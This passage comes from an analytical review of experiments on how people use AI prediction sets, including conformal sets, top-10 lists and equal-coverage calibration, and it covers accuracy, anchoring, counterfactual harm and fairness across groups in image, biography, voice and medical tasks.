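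A label in a small set deserves more weight than a label in a large one. If coverage is 95% for both small and large sets and the person knows nothing else, each label has about a 48% chance of being right in a two-label set and just under 10% in a ten-label set. Someone who gave every included label the same extra weight, whatever the set's size, would therefore over-rely on large sets more than on small ones.

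### Sets compared with single predictions

In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tested advisory use in two experiments. For the first, they recruited 30 people online and split them into two groups of 15. Everyone labelled the same 18 photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. One group saw the classifier's first guess for each image, and the other saw a RAPS set built for 90% coverage. Participants rated the predictions, their own confidence and their trust in the model from 1 to 10.

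| | Single prediction | Prediction set | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 5.43 | 6.94 | 0.003 |
| Confidence in answers | 7.21 | 7.88 | 0.082 |
| Trust in the model | 5.87 | 8.00 | below 0.001 |

People trusted the sets more but were no more accurate with them, which could be a sign of anchoring. But the sets also deserved more trust, because Babbar and colleagues deliberately included six images for which the first guess was wrong and the set contained the true label.

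The classifier guessed wrong on six of the 18 images, so the single-prediction group would have been only 67% accurate if they had followed it blindly. They scored higher than that, so they must have overruled some of the wrong guesses.

On the easiest third of the images, people with sets were more confident than people with single predictions (8.82 compared with 7.88, p = 0.013) but no more accurate. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed an accuracy difference of several percentage points.

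### Larger sets compared with smaller ones

The second experiment tested a method that hands some images to the person and gives smaller sets for the rest. During training, the classifier learns to identify images that a person is likely to label well. The designer also removes such images from the calibration data. The true labels of the remaining images tend to have better scores, so the threshold becomes stricter and the sets shrink. On CIFAR-100, handing over 20% of the images cut the average RAPS set for the others from 3.75 to 2.36 labels at the same coverage level.

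Babbar and colleagues recruited 60 people, again in two groups, to label 15 images. For 12 of the images, one group saw an ordinary RAPS set and the other saw a smaller set, both containing the true label. For a photograph of a cockroach, for example, the larger set listed cockroach, spider, rocket, lizard and otter, while the smaller set listed only cockroach.

For the other three images, the larger set omitted the true label. For example, the set for a photograph of a forest contained willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. The group using the new method saw no set for these images, only a message that the classifier was unsure and was leaving the decision to them.

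People using the new method were right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for people with ordinary sets (p = 0.002). On the 12 images where both sets held the true label, they were right 88% and 81% of the time, respectively, which narrowly misses the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.058). Overall, people using the new method gave about 1.35 more correct answers each, of which about 0.5 came from the three images where the larger sets left out the true label.

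### What does the bias measure show?

Babbar and colleagues measured how far the sets drew people towards wrong labels by calculating the share of answers that were both wrong and in the set. On the 12 images, this share was 0.063 with the smaller sets and 0.189 with the larger ones. On the three images whose larger sets held only wrong labels, it was 0.933. They describe these results as a bias towards incorrect predictions.

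However, the measure can rise as the set grows, even if people ignore the set. Suppose people looking at a blurred photograph of a cat answer "dog" 8% of the time, "fox" 7% and "rabbit" 5%, whatever the set contains. The measure is then 8% for the set {cat, dog} and 20% for {cat, dog, fox, rabbit}. Babbar and colleagues acknowledge that larger sets contain more wrong labels and so allow more ambiguity.

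Combining their bias measure with their accuracy figures shows how much this could matter on the 12 images.

| Share of answers | Smaller sets | Larger sets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88% | 81% |
| Wrong and in the set | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| Wrong and outside the set | about 6% | close to 0% |

With the larger sets, wrong answers that were in the set rose by 12.6 percentage points, but total errors rose by only about 7 points because wrong answers from outside the set almost disappeared. Two explanations fit these totals. Some people may have given the same wrong answer in both conditions, with only the larger set listing it. Others may have stopped considering unlisted labels when they saw a longer list.

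The 7 extra points of error with larger sets don't settle the question either. They could be mistakes that people would have made anyway, and that the smaller sets prevented by leaving out the wrong labels. The set in the cockroach example, for instance, left out every alternative.

When a set omits the true label, every answer taken from it is wrong, so the figure of 0.933 is just the share of answers that people took from the set. With 30 people and three images, it corresponds to 84 out of 90 answers. That share isn't unusually high when the set is only advice. In the 2024 trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people took between 92% and 99% of their answers from conformal sets, nearly all of which contained the true label.

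On the 12 images where the larger sets contained the true label, the adoption rate was close to 100%. People therefore chose a label outside the set slightly more often when the true label was missing, but they rarely seem to have noticed that it was missing.

Adoption isn't always this high. In the image-labelling experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of people shown conformal sets chose all their answers from the sets when the images were ordinary, but only 48% did when the images had unfamiliar distortions.

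### The missing comparison

To find out how many of these errors the sets caused, researchers need to know how often unaided people choose the same wrong labels. Babbar and colleagues asked 20 unaided people to label 15 CIFAR-100 images, and 69% of the answers were correct. But the researchers picked those images at random and don't break down the wrong answers.

The three images with misleading sets allow a partial comparison, because only one group saw the sets. The reported averages imply that the group without sets was right about 28% of the time. The other group chose 93.3% of its answers from the sets, which contained only wrong labels, so it was right at most 6.7% of the time. Both groups saw the same images, so image difficulty can't explain the gap. Seeing the sets probably led people to mislabel some images they would otherwise have labeled correctly.

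These figures also give a range for the lists' influence. Without a list, about 72% of answers were wrong. If all of those wrong answers happened to match labels on the hidden list, showing the list raised the share of answers using those labels from 72% to 93%, an increase of about 21 percentage points. If none matched, the share rose by the full 93 points. The actual increase was probably somewhere in between, because many people might mistake a forest for a willow tree without seeing a list, but few would call it a crocodile.

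The comparison has two weaknesses. The message that the classifier was unsure may have encouraged people to look harder than they would have without it. The comparison also used only three images, and another three might give a much larger or smaller effect.

The comparison doesn't establish over-reliance either. Participants read that the classifier was 90% sure that the answer was on the list. They couldn't know that the answer was missing for three of the 15 images, which left actual coverage at 80%. Following the list was reasonable if they had little idea what a picture showed.

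### Does it matter that the researchers picked the images?

Babbar and colleagues chose the images for both experiments by what the sets contained. This voided the coverage guarantee, as Cresswell and colleagues point out, and it also favoured the new method. On 12 of the images, the smaller set still contained the true label. On the other three, the ordinary sets failed and the new method gave no list that could mislead.

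The overall gap of 76% to 67% therefore does not estimate what the method would achieve on ordinary images. But when people in the experiment saw different lists for the same image, they made somewhat more errors with the longer list, even though both lists contained the true label. They also nearly always followed a list that left the true label out. How often people would make that second kind of error in practice depends on how often sets omit the true label.

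### Error counts from the 2,751-person study

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the lower accuracy under advisory use by comparing two counts. Across 1,080 images, there were consistently fewer right answers when the set omitted the true label than wrong answers when the set contained it. This pattern could also suggest anchoring.

Anchoring and image difficulty both predict this pattern. People who neglect unlisted labels rarely find the right one when the set omits it, and people who give listed labels too much credit often choose a wrong one. Difficulty could have the same effect because images that the classifier gets badly wrong are often hard for people too, so they would rarely find the omitted label even if they ignored the set. People also make mistakes on blurred photographs when the right label is listed.

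The comparison is even less informative than it looks, because simple arithmetic links the two counts. People's correct answers consist of the cases where the set contains the true label, minus the failures, plus the escapes. As shares of all cases:

failures − escapes = coverage − assisted accuracy

Failures therefore outnumber escapes whenever people's accuracy is below coverage, whatever causes their errors. At 95% coverage, Giacchetta and colleagues estimated accuracy under advisory use at about 85.5%, so failures must have exceeded escapes by about 9.5% of all cases.

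The counts also don't fully explain why accuracy was lower than under strict use. Many of the failures may have been wrong choices from the list, which people can also make under strict use. A better explanation would compare the escapes with only those failures that strict use would have prevented.

The interface may also have discouraged people from choosing labels outside the set. The researchers encouraged people to choose from the set, and anyone who wanted another label had to select "Other" first. Either the instructions or the extra step could have led someone to choose from the set without believing that its labels were more likely to be right.

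The public data from this study allow a better test. Because the sets for each image are nested, each wrong label first appears at a known set size. Researchers could compare how often people choose that label just before and after it appears. A jump would be evidence that listing a label leads people to choose it, although part of the jump could come from the extra step needed to choose an unlisted label. Researchers could also test whether people are worse at finding the right label when a list omits it by comparing the escape rate with unaided accuracy on the same images.

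### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that includes the comparison Babbar and colleagues lacked. Thirteen family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the others, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor never saw its suggestions, so the researchers could count how often doctors arrived at its wrong diagnoses by themselves.

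When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%) where the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 19 of the 47 (40%) where the doctor couldn't. At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred even if the doctor hadn't seen the suggestion, so the 29 can't all be attributed to doctors following bad advice.

The remaining difference of about 16 percentage points is too uncertain to show that the suggestions influenced the doctors. The odds ratio was 2.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 5.19 (p = 0.09), which is compatible with no effect or a large one. The comparison is also not quite exact, because the assistant based its suggestions on each conversation, and doctors who could see its prompts may have asked different questions. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes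 the assistant.

The assistant still helped on average. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and they included the correct one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. Even if some doctors followed wrong suggestions, that wouldn't make their general reliance on the assistant unreasonable.

Another medical study, *AISIM* (2025), found clearer evidence that wrong suggestions influence radiologists and general practitioners. When all three of the AI's top suggestions were wrong, clinicians using the tool had 3.8 times the odds of giving a diagnosis that matched one of them, compared with clinicians not using it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.8). If 20% would have matched without the tool, this odds ratio would imply about 49% with it, with a confidence interval of 29% to 69%. The clinicians' experience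 made no clear difference.

These medical results make it likely that wrong suggestions lead people to give some answers they would not have given otherwise. But neither study varied the number of suggestions to measure whether longer lists lead to more wrong answers. Comparing right and wrong suggestions also doesn't show how much more likely people are to pick a label simply because it is listed.

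Stewart and Kukucka (2025) held difficulty fixed in a different way in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They asked 149 people to compare a photograph of a robber with three candidate faces that a recognition program had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the robber. They randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the faces, so the scores did not indicate who looked most like the robber.

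People rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, with averages of 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20 on a seven-point scale. But the scores had no detectable effect on which face they identified. Of the 110 people who picked a candidate, 34.5% chose the face with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the lowest. So advice can apparently change how plausible an option looks without changing the final choice.

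Even the effect on the ratings might have come from the order of the faces alone, because the face with the highest score always came first on the page and the one with the lowest came last. Stewart and Kukucka also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

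Both of these experiments concern the order or scores of the options on a list. In the face experiment, 110 of 149 people picked someone from a list with no right answer, but every group saw the program's list and nobody could choose an unlisted face. To isolate the effect of being listed, researchers could show everyone the same full menu of labels and randomly decide whether a particular wrong label also appears among the suggestions. They could then vary the accuracy of the lists, and tell people what it is, to test whether people give the suggestions more weight than that accuracy justifies.

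## Can a prediction set leave people worse off than no help?

A prediction set can leave people worse off than no help, usually because it omits the right answer rather than because it is too long. If people must choose from the set, a set that lists every label gives them the same choice they have without help. Very large sets can therefore erase the benefit, but they shouldn't push accuracy below the unaided level. Accuracy can fall below that level only if the sets omit true labels, break the monotonicity assumption by making the choice harder than the full list of labels does, or affect people in some other way, such as by anchoring them or wasting their time.

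### When people must choose from the set

Under strict use, a set that omits the true label costs people every answer they would have got right alone. Over all cases:

change in accuracy = coverage × (accuracy given inclusion − unaided accuracy on those cases) − (1 − coverage) × unaided accuracy on the other cases

Under the monotonicity assumption, the first part is never negative, so accuracy can fall by no more than the second part. Suppose coverage is 95%, and people working alone would be right in 40% of the cases where the set omits the true label. Those omissions reduce overall accuracy by 2 percentage points, so accuracy falls on net only if people gain less than about 2.1 points on the other 95% of cases. As coverage approaches 100%, the possible loss approaches zero.

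Short sets from a weak classifier are the bigger risk. If every set holds one label, people under strict use are exactly as accurate as the classifier. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* compares five classifiers on the noisy photographs from the 2,751-person study, which people label with 77.1% accuracy on their own. Two of the classifiers are more accurate than that, but the other three are 72.7%, 72.2% and 69.1% accurate, so single-label sets from them would make people 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate than they are alone. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used the most accurate of the five, so even single-label sets would have helped their participants on average.

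Prediction sets can raise average accuracy and still make some decisions worse. Suppose doctors diagnose 760 of 1,000 patients correctly alone and 880 with the sets. The sets might have corrected 145 mistakes and caused 25 new ones, so 25 patients would have received the right diagnosis without the sets. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm* found that every setting it tested caused some harm of this kind, except the one that always lists every label. On the noisy photographs, the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% cap on harm. On two less noisy versions, designers could reduce harm with very little loss of accuracy.

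The paper also gives a way to enforce such a cap. The designer collects people's unaided answers to n calibration cases. For each possible threshold, the designer counts the cases where the person was right alone but the prediction set omits the true label. A threshold is acceptable if this count plus one, divided by n + 1, is no higher than the cap. With a 1% cap, the count must be zero for 120 cases but can reach nine for 1,000. Small calibration sets therefore rule out many thresholds that actually meet the cap.

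This guarantee depends on the person-by-person form of monotonicity. Under the weaker average form, the upper bound on harm was about 23% at every threshold for the classifier in the 2,751-person study. The bound is so high because it includes every case where people were wrong on their own and the set contains the true label. Even for a full set, which can't harm anyone under strict use, the bound equals the unaided error rate.

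### When people can ignore the set

Advisory use seems safer because anyone who ignores the list keeps their unaided accuracy, but a list can still mislead people. Sets containing only wrong labels seem to have done so in a small experiment by Babbar and colleagues.

A long list also takes time to read. Reading all 16 labels takes a few seconds, but with 1,000 labels, a person without help would probably type a guess into a search box, which could be faster than reading a list of 90 suggestions. With that many labels, showing the full list is not equivalent in practice to giving no help, even though both allow the same answers.

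### An experiment with 1,000 labels

Zhang and colleagues tested advisory use on a task of this size. They preregistered the experiment and recruited 600 people online, all in the United States, with 150 assigned to each of four displays:

- no predictions
- the classifier's first guess, with its probability
- a top-10 list, with probabilities
- a conformal set built with RAPS for 95% coverage, in order of the classifier's confidence but without probabilities

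The researchers excluded one person from the group with no predictions, which left 599 participants. Everyone could choose any of the 1,000 labels by typing a word or browsing a tree of categories. People who saw predictions could also click on one to find related labels. Participants earned $4 plus 25 cents for each correct answer.

Each person labelled 16 photographs from a pool of 80. Four of the 16 were ordinary and 12 were corrupted with heavy blur, snow or frost effects. Zhang and colleagues had tried 15 kinds of corruption and kept the five that most reduced the classifier's accuracy. They also balanced the images by difficulty and by whether the conformal set was small or large for its group, which gave eight groups of ten images.

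"Easy" and "hard" describe difficulty for the classifier. The cut-off implies that an image counted as easy if the classifier gave the true label a probability of at least about 0.49. The classifier's first guess was right for every easy image in the pool.

| Images | Set size group | Average conformal set | First guess correct | Top-10 coverage | Conformal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, easy | Smaller | 2.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
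| Ordinary, easy | Larger | 19.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary, hard | Smaller | 8.0 | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Ordinary, hard | Larger | 51.5 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Corrupted, easy | Smaller | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted, easy | Larger | 28.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted, hard | Smaller | 30.1 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Corrupted, hard | Larger | 90.8 | 10% | 20% | 90% |

The next table gives people's accuracy in percent, estimated with a statistical model that allows for differences between participants. Brackets hold 95% intervals. A dash means that Zhang and colleagues graph the result without giving the number.

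| Images | No help | First guess | Top-10 list | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, easy, both sizes | – | – | – | about 82 |
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | – | 55.6 (47.2–63.7) | 64.5 (56.4–71.7) | 74.2 (66.5–81.3) |
| Ordinary, hard, larger sets | – | – | – | 52.8 (43.5–60.9) |
| Corrupted, easy, both sizes | about 38 | 89.6 (85.5–93.4) | 85.7 (81.0–89.6) | 79.5 (75.1–83.6) |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 23.6 (19.3–27.6) | 16.9 (13.5–20.7) | 36.3 (31.4–41.3) | 45.1 (41.0–51.6) |
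| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 52.2 (47.0–57.7) | 40.9 (36.1–46.0) | 30.1 (25.3–34.4) | 51.1 (45.9–56.5) |

The two figures marked "about" follow from the overall averages that Zhang and colleagues report, if each group of images counts equally.

### Did the sets do worse than no help?

Among the groups with published figures for both displays, people with conformal sets scored below people with no help in only one group, the hard corrupted images with larger sets, which averaged 91 suggestions. The gap was 1.1 points and the intervals almost coincide, so this is best read as no difference in accuracy.

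In the other groups of corrupted images, the sets roughly doubled accuracy on the easy images and raised it by about 21 points on the hard images with smaller sets. On ordinary images, average accuracy was 73% with the sets and 53% without help. People could still have done worse with the sets in one group of ordinary images, most likely the hard images with larger sets, where people with sets were right only 52.8% of the time.

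However, another measure makes it less likely that the displays left people worse off on hard ordinary images with larger sets. Zhang and colleagues counted the steps in the category tree between each answer and the true label, so a correct answer scores zero and a wrong answer scores higher the further it is from the true label. For these images, the average distance was 3.83 steps without help and between about 3.0 and 3.4 with any of the three displays.

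Only the short displays clearly left people worse off than no help. On the hard corrupted images with larger prediction sets, people who saw top-10 lists were 22 points less accurate than people with no help, and people who saw only the AI's first guess were 11 points less accurate. On the hard corrupted images with smaller sets, the first guess was always wrong, and people who saw it were about 7 points less accurate than people with no help, although the intervals overlap slightly.

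The top-10 result shows how much advice can reduce accuracy when it omits the answer. The lists contained the true label for two of the ten images in that group. If the lists did no harm on those two, they must have lowered accuracy on the other eight by about 28 points on average. People could have ignored the lists and used the search tools, as the group with no help did. They may have anchored on the lists, or they may have spent their limited effort on the lists and stopped there. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

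Ten suggestions did more damage than one, even though the top-10 list always includes the first guess and held the answer slightly more often. A single wrong guess may be easier to dismiss. Among people shown one guess, 60% said they used the category tree to find a better match, compared with about a quarter of people shown longer displays. On corrupted images, only 3% of people shown one guess took all their answers from the predictions, compared with 25% of those shown top-10 lists. But the greater damage from top-10 lists appeared in a group of only ten images. On the hard corrupted images with smaller sets, where the top-10 lists held the answer 60% of the time, people shown the lists did much better than those shown a single guess.

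### Did the sets do better than shorter lists?

On easy corrupted images, participants shown conformal sets were 79.5% accurate, compared with 85.7% for top-10 lists and 89.6% for the classifier's first guess alone. All three displays always included the correct label, so a longer list could only add wrong ones. The choice of images also favoured the single guess, which was always right on easy images. Someone who always took the first label in the conformal set would have scored 100% too, but participants couldn't know which images were easy for the classifier.

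Length doesn't fully explain the gap, because Zhang and colleagues found similar results for the smaller and larger sets in this group, and the smaller sets averaged five labels, half as many as a top-10 list. They suggest that the probabilities on the top-10 lists helped people pick the right label, but nobody saw the same list with and without probabilities.

On hard corrupted images, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with top-10 lists, even though the conformal sets averaged 30 labels in one group and 91 in the other. This is probably because the conformal sets grew with the classifier's uncertainty and still contained the true label for 90% of these images, while the coverage of the top-10 lists fell to 60% and 20% in the two groups.

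A larger set improves accuracy when c′/c > g/g′, which can be roughly checked here. In the group with smaller sets, going from the top-10 list to the conformal set raised coverage from 60% to 90%, a ratio of 1.5. If all correct answers came from the lists, people picked the right label in about 60% of the cases where the top-10 list contained it and 50% of the cases where the conformal set did, a ratio of 1.2. By this estimate, the gain in coverage outweighed the drop in how often people picked the right label from the list. People could also find labels outside the lists, so these selection rates are upper limits, but the comparison would reverse only if the share of correct answers found with the search tools differed greatly between the two conditions.

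In the group with larger sets, coverage rose from 20% with top-10 lists to 90% with conformal sets, so the condition is even easier to meet. People with top-10 lists were right for 30.1% of the images, although the lists contained the answer for only 20%, so at least a third of their correct answers came from outside the list. Finding one label among 91 was still hard, and people with conformal sets were right for 51.1% of the images, well below the sets' 90% coverage.

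This doesn't show that conformal sets are better than fixed-length lists in general. A top-30 or top-90 list might have done as well on these images, but Zhang and colleagues, unlike Cresswell and colleagues, did not include a fixed list with matching coverage. The probabilities also differed between displays. The classifier's probabilities were less reliable on corrupted images, so the numbers beside the top-10 labels may have made people overconfident on those images.

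Whether people do better with conformal sets or top-10 lists also depends on how many images are corrupted. On ordinary images, average accuracy was 76% with the lists and 73% with the sets. On corrupted images, it was 59% with the lists and 63% with the sets. If these figures are taken at face value, the sets give higher accuracy overall only when more than about 40% of the images are as badly corrupted as those in the experiment. Three quarters of the experiment's images were corrupted. In the paper's abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim only "some advantage" for the sets on corrupted images. This fits the evidence better than their statement on the research group's website that the sets "excel" on them.

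### Larger sets did not mark harder images for people

Zhang and colleagues note that on hard corrupted images, accuracy with conformal sets did not fall as the sets grew. People were right 45.1% of the time on a group of images whose sets averaged 30 labels, and 51.1% on a group whose sets averaged 91. But with no help, people were right 23.6% of the time on the first group and 52.2% on the second. At least among the 20 images in these two groups, those the classifier was less certain about were easier for people.

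The larger sets were therefore no better than no help. This may be because people who can recognise an image gain little from a list, or because 91 labels are too many to search. The images differed between the two groups, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

On hard ordinary images, accuracy was 52.8% with larger sets and 74.2% with smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that longer lists were more tiring to search. Image difficulty probably explains part of the difference, because unaided answers were also further from the truth in the group with larger sets (3.83 steps compared with 2.44).

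### How far does the advantage on corrupted images extend?

The large sets did better because their coverage stayed high on corrupted images. This was not guaranteed, because Zhang and colleagues had calibrated the sets on ordinary photographs. Across 25,000 photographs for each kind of corruption, coverage ranged from 91% for one kind of blur to 72% for another, with an average of about 80%. In the much smaller pool that participants saw, coverage on corrupted images was 95%. Half of those images were easy, and for these the set always contained the true label.

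People might have done worse with sets at 80% coverage, especially the roughly half of participants who always chose an answer from the set when the image was corrupted.

In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman, one of the experiment's authors, wrote that the team would ideally have tested sets whose stated coverage was false, but that making coverage drop as sharply as the accuracy of the first guess would have taken a lot of cherry-picking. She concluded that the results are most informative for situations where people expect conformal sets to degrade less sharply than other displays, and she doubted that a designer could reliably know this in advance.

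The effect also depends on the kind of corruption. Heavy blur made the photographs harder for both people and the classifier. If a change misled only the classifier, people would have more correct answers to lose by following its list. The hard corrupted images with larger sets come closest to this. People alone were right for about half of them, while the classifier's first guess was right for a tenth. For these images, both shorter displays made people less accurate, and the conformal sets did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions could be better in such cases, although a system would first need a way to detect them.

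### What people did with the lists, and what they would pay

Participants spent about 20 minutes on average. Those with top-10 lists or conformal sets took only a little longer than the others, even though some sets held more than 90 labels.

People's own accounts suggest why. About 39% of those with conformal sets said they looked at the predictions first and then judged them, while 23% formed an opinion before checking the list. Another 10% used the list only when they had no idea what the image showed. Of the 26 who said they trusted the predictions, half focused on the top labels. Because the sets were ordered by confidence, these people could treat a set of 90 labels as a much shorter list. An unordered set of that length would probably have been harder to use.

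After the last image, Zhang and colleagues asked people how much of a possible $8 they would pay to use the same display again. The average offers were similar, and their intervals overlapped.

| Display | Average offer | Median offer | Extra earnings compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | $1.70 | $1.00 | $0.86 |
| Top-10 list | $1.84 | $1.50 | $0.88 |
| Conformal set | $1.78 | $1.00 | $0.98 |

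On average, people offered to pay about twice what the displays earned them, but a minority of high offers raised the averages. The median offer for conformal sets was almost exactly what the sets earned. People valued the top-10 lists at least as highly as the sets, although the lists earned them slightly less and did the most damage on one group of images. A display's popularity is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps people. The offers were also hypothetical, and nobody had used more than one display or knew how they would have done without help.

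## Do stronger coverage guarantees for groups and rare classes help?

Prediction sets can have good average coverage and still miss the true label much more often for one group than for everyone else. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports such a gap in predictions of how much medical care people in the United States use. The outcome is a number, so each prediction is a range instead of a list of labels. With one calibration for everyone at a coverage level of 90%, the ranges contained the true value for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people.

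Their remedy is equal coverage, which requires every protected group, such as a race, sex or age group, to have the same coverage level. The designer sorts the calibration cases by group and calculates a separate threshold for each. Class-by-class coverage applies the same idea to the labels. For each class, however rare, the prediction sets must include the true label at least 90% of the time.

### Why a stricter guarantee makes some sets larger

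Suppose two groups are equally common, and a shared threshold of 0.85 gives 95% coverage in the first and 85% in the second. Calibrating each group separately to 90% coverage might lower the first group's threshold to 0.60 and raise the second's to 0.95. A case with the earlier probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03 gets a set of three labels under the shared threshold. Under separate thresholds, it gets one label if it belongs to the first group and four if it belongs to the second, although the model's output is identical.

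The medical data followed this pattern. Equal coverage widened the average range for white people from 2.91 to 3.15, on a logarithmic scale, and narrowed it for non-white people from 2.91 to 2.74.

Class-by-class coverage can also add labels to the prediction sets of cases from other classes. The designer doesn't know the true class of a new case, so each label is tested against its own threshold and enters any set where it passes. If the model is bad at recognising wolves, "wolf" might need a probability of only 0.01, which would put it in the sets of many dogs as well as wolves. At a 90% coverage level, a class with fewer than nine calibration cases enters every set, because the threshold is set by a score whose rank is higher than the number of scores in the class.

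Romano and colleagues anticipated the objection that giving groups ranges of different lengths is itself unfair. They answer that a wide range accurately shows how uncertain the model's predictions are for a group, and may prompt someone to collect more data or improve the model. This is a reasonable defence of equal coverage as a way to report the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether people make fairer decisions with the resulting sets.

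### Trials with equal coverage

Cresswell and colleagues tested this in preregistered trials, which they posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks, and randomly assigned the people in each task to four arms of 50. After 20 practice cases, everyone answered 50 test cases and saw the right answer after each.

- **Photographs:** people saw a photograph for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 labels. The groups were younger, middle, older and unknown age.
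- **Biographies:** people read a short biography and chose from ten occupations. The groups were women and men.
- **Voices:** people heard an actor speak a short phrase and chose from eight emotions. The groups were again women and men.

Participants in the first arm had no help. The second arm saw ordinary conformal sets, calibrated on all groups together, and the third saw conformal sets with equal coverage across groups. The fourth saw sets containing every label above a single probability cut-off. All the sets had a coverage target of 90%, and participants were free to ignore them.

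The next table gives odds ratios relative to no help, adjusted for difficulty. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong one. For a person who is 75% accurate without help, an odds ratio of 1.37 means an accuracy of about 80% with help, and 0.91 means about 73%.

| Task and group | Probability cut-off | Ordinary conformal | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
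| Photographs, middle | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs, older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs, unknown age | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies, women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices, women | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices, men | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

The measure of how unevenly the sets helped different groups is the highest odds ratio in a task divided by the lowest. A value of 1 means every group gained equally.

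| Task | Sets | Largest coverage gap (points) | Largest gap in average size (labels) | Unevenness of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Cut-off | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Photographs | Ordinary | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Cut-off | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Ordinary | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
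| Voices | Cut-off | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| Voices | Ordinary | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices | Equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage worked as designed, but in all three tasks it spread the benefit less evenly than ordinary conformal sets did. The researchers had predicted that the benefit would be less even. The clearest example is the voice task, where ordinary sets helped people about equally with women's and men's voices, while equal coverage helped more with women's voices and had no statistically clear effect with men's.

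The result is only suggestive. Cresswell and colleagues don't report a significance test of the difference between the two methods, relying instead on agreement across the three tasks. If equal coverage made no difference, all three tasks would still differ in the predicted direction about one time in eight. The measure of unevenness also can't fall below 1, so chance alone raises it, especially with four groups. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed older people, or about three of the 50 that each participant saw. None of the odds ratios for that group differs clearly from 1, so the apparent harm to it could be noise.

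### Would equal set sizes be fairer?

Cresswell and colleagues recommend that designers equalise average set size, or the share of sets with only one label, across groups instead of equalising coverage. They base this on the correlation across their nine combinations of task and method. They did not test a method built to equalise either one.

Some of their results don't fit the link between a smaller size gap and a more even benefit. In the biography task, the cut-off sets for women and men differed in size by only 0.01 labels, yet the benefit was as uneven as with equal coverage. In the photograph task, the cut-off sets had a larger size gap than ordinary conformal sets but a more even benefit. Much of the apparent link between size and fairness therefore comes from the contrast between equal coverage and the other two methods, and they differ from it in more than set size.

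Because assignment was random and the model and pool of cases were the same, changing how the sets were calibrated probably changed who benefited. The experiment can't show which property of the sets was responsible, because separate calibration changes their size, coverage and share of singletons together. But the results are evidence against coverage as the main cause, since people gained least on groups whose coverage the method had raised.

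Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, extended the comparison to more methods, using language models in place of people. They reused the three tasks and added a fourth, predicting income brackets from census data. In each task, they fitted lines across five methods and found that the benefit tended to be more even when the size gap was smaller, but less even when the coverage gap was smaller.

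The correlation is weak because it rests on only five points per task, and there are exceptions. On the income data, equal coverage produced the largest size gap of any method, 1.08 labels compared with 0.26 for ordinary sets, but a slightly more even benefit. On the biography task, ordinary sets gave the more even benefit only after Liu and colleagues adjusted for the adoption rate; without the adjustment, the order was reversed. They added it partly because the unadjusted result disagreed with the human trials, so the agreement between the two studies on this task isn't independent confirmation.

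Their figures for the photographs do show how much each choice hurts the worst-served group. The accuracy below is for a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using prediction sets from the same kind of classifier as in the human trials.

| Sets | Younger: coverage | Younger: size | Younger: accuracy | Older: coverage | Older: size | Older: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83.2% | – | – | 65.3% |
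| Ordinary | 95.3% | 2.17 | 85.8% | 84.6% | 2.91 | 69.5% |
| Equal coverage | 92.0% | 1.62 | 87.1% | 89.0% | 4.31 | 65.4% |
| Nearly equal size | 94.6% | 3.47 | 84.5% | 85.7% | 3.53 | 66.1% |
| Similar labels calibrated together | 94.6% | 2.76 | 87.4% | 90.1% | 3.12 | 72.9% |

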